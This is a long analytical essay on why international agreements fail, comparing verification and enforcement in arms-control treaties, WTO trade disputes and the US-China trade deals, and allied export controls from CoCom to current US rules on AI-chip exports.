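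Weapons can become easier to monitor over time. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in silos, while Soviet space rockets were larger and stood on well-known pads. The superpowers then agreed to limit missile launchers without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement to the change in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so their effects can't be separated in this case.

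Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. Only five cases were in the dead zone, and the only agreement they found among those was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no meaningful means of verification. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on few observations, and the researchers coded the cases knowing which treaties existed. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong in the dead zone too.

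### Five agreements compared

The Biological Weapons Convention is one of five agreements that, between them, cover most of the ways in which monitoring and enforcement can fail.

| Agreement | What it limited | Means of checking | How long a breach went unseen or unproved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | All germ weapons | No inspections | About 14 years | Private complaints, then an admission |
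| INF | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then national intelligence | About 6 years | Talks, minor sanctions, US exit |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (North Korea) | Nuclear weapons and undeclared nuclear material | International inspections from 1992 | Months for plutonium, years for enrichment | A temporary freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
| 2015 Iran deal | Uranium enrichment and stocks | Daily inspections and cameras | No serious breach before the US exit | Renewed sanctions, open Iranian breaches, war |
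| New START | Long-range nuclear forces | Inspections and data exchanges | No delay, since Russia refused inspections openly | Matching US measures, then expiry |

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its programme soon after signing in 1972. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medical products. The disguise was convincing because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for vaccines or for warheads.

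In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States demanded an explanation the following year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that believable. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992.

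Britain and the United States responded mildly to the proof, complaining in private, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was making concessions elsewhere. Russia agreed to visits, but these stopped after a few years and never reached the military's own biological laboratories.

In 2001, after six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch or deter cheats and could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets.

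### Breaches that other states found but could not reverse

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF treaty, and each had inspectors at the gates of a missile plant on the other's territory. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the time limit was meant to restrict how much each side could learn about the other's forces.

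According to American officials, Russia began testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in about 2008. They say Russia first flew the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, but officials say Russia combined them to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this, said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaches of its own.

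The United States made its accusation public in July 2014, more than two years before Russia began deploying the missile. It had therefore found the breach within the response window, the time when it could still respond before Russia benefited from the breach. Yet for three years the American response was mostly talk. In December 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and announced research on a similar missile of its own. It left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles that the treaty kept the United States from matching.

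Secrecy about the evidence also slowed the response. The United States did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and NATO did not formally endorse the accusation until December 2018. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A state that publishes its evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next breach. Inspectors could have provided evidence that was easier to share, but the inspections that ended in 2001 would have missed this missile even if they had continued. They covered the gate of a plant at Votkinsk, but a different company, in Yekaterinburg, developed the 9M729.

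International inspectors caught North Korea much faster. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. Within months, their analysis of samples from the Yongbyon nuclear site indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended that decision in June.

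North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006, so other states had about 14 years to respond. The Security Council asked it to comply in May 1993 but imposed no penalty. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in return. Instead, the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years.

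During that time North Korea secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. When the United States confronted it in October 2002, outsiders could not judge how advanced the work was. They first saw a working plant in 2010, when North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists. The confrontation ended the 1994 bargain. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, again announced its withdrawal. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme until after the first test.

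### Agreements that ended in the open

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers had the closest monitoring of the five. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Coe and Vaynman note that the monitoring was comprehensive at civilian plants but left out military bases, where inspectors might have learned things useful for targeting. Within that scope, it caught even trivial breaches. Twice in 2016, inspectors found that Iran had exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, by less than a tonne. Iran then shipped the surplus abroad.

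The IAEA was still reporting Iranian compliance when President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Trump objected to the deal's omissions, such as missiles, and to the expiry dates on its limits. American officials said the withdrawal broke no law because the deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. The United States then restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps, most of which it announced itself. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and giving inspectors less access.

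Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. European governments brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, and another war began on 28 February 2026. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

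The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board that month (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had worked only at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of a reward for nuclear information. A government whose nuclear sites have been bombed in two wars has good reason to fear that inspectors' findings would guide a third attack, but it would also refuse inspections if it were hiding enriched uranium.

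As of late 2026, nothing has replaced the deal. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, describes a "frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments had pledged to end the war and restart nuclear talks, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) indicates that those talks had become uncertain by December. Iran was also considering leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

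From 2011, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, carried on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year, and the two exchanged detailed data. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years without conditions. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons the treaty did not cover.

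The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, while promising to respect its limits. President Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect bomber bases that it was helping Ukraine to attack. His complaint is another example of the trade-off, but it cannot explain Russia's original refusal, because Ukraine's first known attacks on those bases came four months later, in December 2022.

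The United States responded in kind, withholding its own data and keeping Russian inspectors out, but this did not bring Russia back. American officials later said that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but they could not be sure without inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Half a year after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington had declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, the Kremlin said talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

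In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limits. The statement gives inspectors nothing to verify, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

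### Detection or response

In one of the five cases, the Soviet germ-weapons programme, the main failure was detection, meaning that the other parties did not learn of the breach in time to act. In three others, the INF treaty, North Korea and New START, the main failure was response. The other parties knew of the breach but either did too little or could not change the offender's mind. The Iran deal fits neither description, because the United States abandoned it while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

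Some cases involve failures of both detection and response. Detection partly failed with North Korea's enrichment programme, and the response to the Soviet germ-weapons programme was weak even after Pasechnik's defection.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it continues to honour agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This explanation fits the private complaints to Gorbachev and the first three years of the 9M729 dispute. It does not fit North Korea in 1994, when the danger to Seoul held the United States back, or the Iran deal, which Washington stopped honouring first.

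The count is biased towards failures of response because it cannot include undiscovered breaches. The five cases are also unusually troubled. Pressure on a great power sometimes works, since the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The count therefore shows that detection is often not enough, but not how often it fails.

### Whether better monitoring would have saved them

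To show that better monitoring alone would have saved an agreement, a historian would need evidence that the cheating state expected to escape detection and that the other parties would have acted on earlier or clearer proof.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best candidate for an agreement that better monitoring could have saved. Soviet records could show whether leaders would have stopped their weapons programme if they had expected exposure, and Western records could show what governments were prepared to do about violations in the 1970s. But a Soviet government that planned to expand its programme would probably have refused to sign a convention with serious inspections, so better monitoring might have prevented the convention altogether.

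The order of events in the INF treaty dispute suggests that clearer proof of cheating would not have stopped Russia. By the American account, Russia deployed the 9M729 after the United States had publicly accused it of violating the treaty, so exposure did not deter it. Clearer proof could have helped only by bringing in the allies sooner, and Russia did not give up the missile in the eight months between NATO's endorsement of the accusation and the end of the treaty. Russian records might still show that earlier, united pressure, before the missile was ready, would have changed Russia's decision.

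North Korea kept its weapons after its first nuclear test, even though the test removed any doubt about its intentions and brought sanctions. This is weak evidence about what conclusive proof would have done in 1993, because giving up a suspected programme is easier than giving up a bomb. Chinese records would help show whether such proof would have led to early sanctions, since China could have vetoed them.

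Better monitoring would not have helped in the other two cases, and this is clear without archival evidence. Inspectors already had the relevant facts about Iran in 2018, and Russia announced its suspension of New START on television.

A wider test would use cases where monitoring improved while penalties stayed the same. Many states have accepted stronger nuclear inspections since 1997, but those with nothing to hide are the most likely to accept them. Commercial satellite images are more useful because no state can decline to be photographed. They became widely available around 2000. If detection is the main obstacle, breaches visible to satellites, such as new missile bases and reactors, should have become rarer or shorter since then, and should have changed much more than hidden breaches such as work on germ weapons.

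## Whether injured states punish breaches: trade agreements

Detection is mostly less of a problem for trade agreements than for arms control, because exporters notice a new tariff as soon as their next shipment reaches customs. Hidden subsidies are harder to spot, but in a typical trade dispute everyone knows what the accused government did, and the dispute is about whether the rules allowed it. The injured states have to decide how to respond.

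The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, has a procedure for injured states to punish breaches. A government with a complaint first asks the government it accuses for talks. After 60 days it can request a panel, normally three trade specialists, to rule on the case. Until 2019 either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven judges heard cases in groups of three. The members then adopted the ruling unless all of them objected, including the winner, so a great power could not veto a ruling against itself the way it can in the Security Council. The loser had a reasonable time to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it missed the deadline, the winner could ask permission to retaliate, most often by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

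The retaliation is limited to the trade the injured state is currently losing and does not make up for earlier losses. A government can therefore break a rule without penalty while the case lasts. The law professor Rachel Brewster calls this the "remedy gap".

### The steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of 8 to 30 per cent on ten categories of imported steel, to last three years. He used an escape clause called a safeguard, which allows temporary protection when an unforeseen surge of imports seriously injures an industry. The European Union and seven other governments complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel ruled against all ten tariffs in July 2003, and the Appellate Body largely agreed on 10 November. The United States lost because its trade commission had not properly explained how the facts met the conditions for a safeguard,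 according to *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel* (Patterson, 2003).

The EU had prepared its response more than a year earlier. A regulation of June 2002 would automatically put extra duties on $2,243 million of American exports five days after a final ruling, according to an EU statement carried in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard* (2003). Special rules for safeguards let the EU retaliate without giving the United States the usual time to comply. The targets included Harley-Davidson motorcycles, Florida produce and clothes made in the Southeast. A think tank quoted by The Washington Times (2003) said the list was designed "to maximize political pain for Republicans in 2004". Bush repealed the tariffs on 4 December, 11 days before the European duties were due.

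Officials denied that the threat had influenced him, citing changed economic circumstances and a report that the trade commission had published in September. Patterson notes that many people doubted this explanation because the report was already three months old. The timing makes the denial hard to believe, although the tariffs were also raising prices for American firms that used steel. Even so, the steel industry got about 20 of its planned 36 months of protection, and the United States faced no penalty for those months.

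### When a large state absorbs the punishment

The EU has also been punished for a breach. It banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, lost a WTO case in 1998 and missed its deadline to comply the next year. Arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $116.8 million of European goods a year, and the United States put duties of 100 per cent on products such as Roquefort cheese. The EU kept the ban, but in 2009 it settled the dispute by agreeing to admit more hormone-free beef. The United States lifted the last of its duties in 2011.

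The United States endured much heavier retaliation from China. From 2018 it put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods under Section 301, an American law against unfair foreign trade practices. China put tariffs on $110 billion of American goods without waiting for a WTO ruling, and its purchases of American soybeans fell to zero in November 2018. *Trump's trade deal with China* (Hiltzik, 2022) reports that the US government promised farmers about $28 billion in aid. The government kept its tariffs, and most were still in force in May 2026, according to *Section 301 and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

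A threat to $2.2 billion of exports apparently changed American policy in 2003, but retaliation against $110 billion did not change it after 2018. Bush had wanted temporary relief for one industry and by then had already provided more than half of it. The tariffs on China were part of a contest over technology, and a government worried about relative gains could count China's losses as a benefit. The EU also had a WTO ruling in its favor. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that matching retaliation works best when the offender places little value on the breach.

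Small states have even less chance of getting a large state to change its policy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. It did not retaliate for years afterwards, and the United States kept the restrictions.

### What counts as complying with a ruling

Most governments that lose a WTO case comply, at least formally. Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal affairs division, found in *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (2007) that losing governments had almost always said they would comply and that most had already done so. Compliance here means changing the offending measure, which a government can do without letting in more goods.

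In *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?* (2016), Stephen Chaudoin, Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc looked instead at imports of the disputed products and found that disputes generally did not increase them. By contrast, Michael Bechtel and Thomas Sattler's *What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?* (2015) estimated that complainants' exports in the affected sectors rose by about $10.5 billion in the three years after a panel ruling. A sector covers much more than the goods in dispute, so some of that growth may have had other causes.

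A government can also accept a ruling and never fully comply with it. In November 2026, the United States was still filing status reports on a dispute over Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

### Breaking a rule at a price

Limits on retaliation may help an agreement survive. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) make this argument about escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Governments signing a trade agreement do not know how much pressure they will later face to protect an industry. If the agreement has no exceptions, a government under enough pressure will abandon it.

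Suppose a government gains 1 from breaking a trade rule in an ordinary year. In a rare year, when a large industry is failing just before an election, it gains 8. If the agreement ended, it would lose 6 in future trade. With no escape clause, it complies in ordinary years but breaks the agreement in the rare one, for a net gain of 2. If two governments each have a one-in-ten chance of such a year, the agreement lasts about five years on average.

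Now suppose that either government may break the rule for a year if it accepts a penalty of 3. It still complies in ordinary years. In the rare year it breaks the rule and gains 5 after the penalty, which is more than the 2 it would get by ending the agreement, so the agreement survives. The penalty has to be above 1, or the government would break the rule every year and the rule would have no effect. It also has to be below 6, or the government would rather lose the agreement than accept the penalty.

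If retaliation must match the harm, a state can in effect continue a breach by accepting roughly equal harm in return. The United States has even paid cash to avoid retaliation by Brazil. After losing a case over its cotton subsidies, it agreed in 2010 to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147.3 million a year while the subsidies continued. The two governments settled the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

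Some lawyers reject the view that a government may break trade rules as long as it accepts the penalty. John Jackson, a leading scholar of trade law, argued that a government that loses a case has a legal duty to change the offending measure, and WTO rules do describe retaliation as temporary. The penalty also depends on which country was harmed. The retaliation available to Antigua was too small to move the United States. A government that imposes an illegal safeguard faces no penalty until the ruling.

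### What changed when appeals stopped

WTO members appointed appeal judges by consensus, so any government could block an appointment, even though none could block a ruling on its own. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was creating obligations that governments had never accepted. It began blocking all new appointments in 2017, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case.

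A government that loses before a WTO panel can now file an appeal that nobody will hear. Members cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending, so the winner does not get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. In September 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed the next month, which left the ruling without legal force.

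In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body for the 102nd time. The United States refused, citing 56 examples of what it considered overreach. The WTO reports that at the same meeting the United States also rejected Brazil's request for a panel on extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. Brazil can get its panel by asking a second time, but the United States could then block a ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

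Other members have tried to limit the damage. The EU, China, Brazil and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them. In 2021 the EU also gave itself legal power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. This restores the threat of a penalty, but no WTO arbitrator has to approve its size first. Panel rulings still seem useful in bargaining. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked members to delay considering a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars while they look for a settlement.

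### Phase One, a deal without a judge

The United States also tried leaving enforcement entirely to the two parties in the Phase One agreement it signed with China in January 2020. The agreement covered technology transfer, intellectual property and purchases of American goods. A government with a complaint had to take it to the accused government's dispute office and then to ministers. If they could not agree, the complaining government could impose whatever proportionate penalty it thought appropriate. The accused government could not retaliate if it thought the penalty had been imposed in good faith, and its remedy otherwise was to leave the agreement.

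*The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) doubted that the chapter would change much. The United States was already imposing tariffs whenever it was unhappy with China, and without a neutral ruling China had little reason to respond differently.

China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. The increase was to consist of $77.7 billion in manufactured goods, $52.4 billion in energy, $37.9 billion in services and $32 billion in farm goods. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the results. Including the 2017 baseline, China had promised to buy $502.4 billion. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent, according to The Wire China (2022). Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have come to $302.4 billion,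 so China bought none of the promised increase and fell nearly $14 billion below the baseline.

It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. The pandemic stopped most tourism and business travel, an important part of the promised services. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max had already hurt aircraft sales. Oil industry leaders told American officials soon after the signing that they could not supply the promised amount of energy. But Mullen reports in *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’* that Bown found the worldwide slump in goods trade had mostly spared China's imports, and that farm purchases reached 83 per cent of their target. In May 2026 Bown told Semafor that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic".

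The United States did not use its power under the agreement to impose a penalty. The Diplomat (2021) suggested that this was partly because China could respond by withdrawing, which would do more harm than the penalty. American tariffs on Chinese goods still averaged about 19.3 per cent after the deal, so the United States had already imposed many of the tariffs it might have threatened.

In October 2025, less than a week before President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) opened a Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept the phase-one trade agreement. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) found it surprising that the notice announcing the investigation did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure. Wang (2026) reports in *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* that the investigation was still going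 in February 2026, when China rejected the accusation and told Washington not to "shift blame".

### The 2025 truce and rare earths

By then the two governments had a different bargain. In April 2025, as they raised tariffs on each other, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). American factories soon ran short of the metals, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that May. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products made with Chinese material.

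Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended some measures, including fees on Chinese ships. The American notice in the Federal Register (2025) described the US suspension as "premised upon China's commitment to negotiate". The truce did not end the April licensing requirement.

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November, would be extended to 10 January 2027. He said that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was falling short on other farm goods (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). China confirmed the extension on 9 November. It kept a 10 per cent tariff on American goods and continued to suspend another of 24 per cent (*China extends US trade truce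 by 2 months*, AsiaOne, 2026). The two sides had also proposed a $60 billion package of tariff cuts but had not finalised it.

After a summit in May 2026 they created a Board of Trade to manage trade between them. Bown thought such a body could improve communication and help ensure that promised purchases happened. The board first met on 13 November, by video conference, so it has had little time to show results (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports that Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami later that month. That meeting would leave them only a few weeks before the truce expires.

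China's rare earth shipments have been uneven. Its magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes supplies to the United States as "throttled". In August the United States received 512 tonnes of magnets, 13 per cent less than a year earlier and 20 per cent less than in July (*China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, MiningMX, 2026). US-bound exports of yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engines, had risen in July. China's total rare earth exports for January to October were 8.7 per cent lower by weight than a year before (*Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%*, ПРАЙМ, 2026).

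These figures do not prove that China broke the truce, because monthly orders vary and buyers who stockpiled may need less later. But the licensing system lets Chinese officials slow exports without announcing it, and an American buyer cannot easily tell a deliberate delay from slow paperwork.

### Whether dependence worked better than law

The truce has held for more than a year, most plausibly because the two countries depend on each other. China had shown that it could stop American production lines, while the United States could close a large market to Chinese goods and withhold technology, including advanced chips. The WTO could not have enforced the truce, since either government could have blocked an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

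Yet the truce is shallow by the standard that Downs and colleagues use, because each government mostly promises not to impose penalties that it had only recently announced or threatened. The promises to buy goods required more, and China has kept them less consistently. Dependence did not make Phase One work, although the two countries traded heavily when they signed it. The leverage may also fade as each side looks for other suppliers. In August 2026, the US government was planning $500 million in grants for domestic minerals projects.

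American courts have also constrained the tariffs by holding those imposed under an emergency powers law invalid. They based this on American law, not on any promise to China, and the effect may be temporary. According to AsiaOne, China has noted that the United States intends to replace those tariffs with new ones under Section 301, and says it may adjust its own tariffs in response.

Mutual dependence protects only states that have something important to withhold. Since January 2026, China has restricted magnet exports to Japan while supplying most of the world freely. Brazil is still trying to get a WTO panel to examine its dispute with the United States. Smaller states had more protection when the WTO procedure worked. New Zealand and Norway were among the complainants in the steel case and also benefited when Bush lifted the tariffs, though neither could have put much pressure on the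 United States alone.

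## Whether allies hold to joint export controls

Japan is one of the few countries that refuse to sell China their most advanced chipmaking machines, and it also has trouble buying Chinese magnets. An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending a listed technology abroad, and it has little effect if the buyer can get the technology from another seller. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives two reasons why the US Congress wants allies to adopt the same limits: this leaves the buyer fewer other sources, and it keeps American exporters from losing sales to less restricted competitors. Only the selling countries have made commitments, so China breaks no agreement by developing substitutes or by failing to stop smugglers, even if the smugglers break American law.

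Whether a supplier is tempted to sell depends on how much it fears the target and on what the other suppliers do. Suppose a supplier earns 2 by selling a machine, and every supplier loses 3 in security once the target has one. Only the first sale does this harm. If nobody else sells, a supplier ends up with −1 by selling and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. If somebody else is going to sell anyway, it ends up with −1 by selling and −3 by holding back, so it sells too. Now suppose one supplier fears the target less and puts its loss at 1. It gains by selling whatever the others do, and once it sells, the others have no reason to hold back. A penalty of more than 1 on that one supplier could keep all of them from selling.

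### CoCom and its exceptions

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. CoCom had about a dozen staff in Paris and kept secret lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items had to request an exception, which any other member could veto. But each government decided for itself whether to ask, and CoCom had no penalty for one that didn't.

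CoCom's members had different amounts at stake in trade with the East. In the early 1980s, it made up 1.7 per cent of American exports but between 2 and 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France. Investigators found that the French had exported them without asking CoCom. France never admitted this, so CoCom turned down the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale, although the Soviet Union still got its presses.

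American pressure on the allies varied. A 1951 law denied American aid to countries that let strategic goods through, but this threat weakened as Europe recovered. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Yet Wrubel says that until 1987 the United States overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressing them would destroy CoCom. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the same problem in other groups, whose members hesitate to punish a partner they need.

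### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

An American spy ring had told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a trade organisation that King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* links to the KGB, began looking for machines to cut quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes. Its export papers described a simpler two-axis machine for civilian use in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the contract was worth $17 million and that lawyers investigating for Toshiba found the subsidiary's top management had approved it.

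The United States gave Japan intelligence about the sale in 1986, and Japan denied it. A CIA officer's account, *The Toshiba Case* (1990), records two more denials over the following months. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987, after the United States had presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting. Japan began its own only after American newspapers reported the story that April, and it had admitted the breach by July.

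Both governments then acted quickly. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed a stricter export law. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened prison terms for violations and planned to raise its number of inspectors from 34 to 80. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned. In Washington, members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers and proposed banning the company's goods.

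The Reagan administration opposed the bans. A paper in the CIA's files argues that punishment would reduce foreign support for stronger controls, and a September 1987 document at the Reagan Library objects that the problem was broader than two firms. American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against the bans. In August 1988, Congress passed a narrower version that barred imports from the two subsidiaries and government contracts with their parent companies for three years.

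Japan had already changed its export control system by the time Congress imposed sanctions, so the threat of sanctions seems to have influenced it more than the sanctions themselves. Toshiba sold at least $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States, far more than the Soviet contract was worth. But Congress sanctioned only the Japanese and Norwegian companies, which had become notorious. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

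The evidence of damage is also weaker than the outrage suggested. Pentagon officials said the United States would need to spend $25 to $30 billion to recover its lead in tracking submarines, while a newspaper reported only that modifying detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more submarine spending. If other firms had sold so many machines, it is also hard to tell how much quieter Toshiba's four made the Soviet fleet.

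### Why one member can block Wassenaar

CoCom depended on a common enemy. According to the National Academies, much of Europe, especially Germany, began to see the East as a market as the Soviet bloc broke up. In May 1990 the United States proposed cutting the lists of controlled items to a core of advanced ones, and CoCom closed in March 1994.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members. Each government decides what to license and tells the others about some of its decisions. Members cannot veto each other's sales, as they could under CoCom, but any member can block a new control because changes to the control lists still require consensus. Russia, once the main target, is now a member, so after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it could block new entries aimed at its own suppliers. In 2024 several members, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, instead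 used their national laws to adopt matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology.

### Advanced chips and the reach of American law

The United States did not use Wassenaar for its main controls on AI chips either. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling versions with slower links to China. A year later the government replaced the test for links with one based on computing power, which covered those versions, and extended the limits to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

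Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it. The chip may contain no American parts, but the factory uses American machines and software. Because of this, the rule requires an American license if the chip is powerful enough and is going to a restricted customer or country. A factory that ships it without a license risks fines and the loss of the American machines and servicing it needs to keep running.

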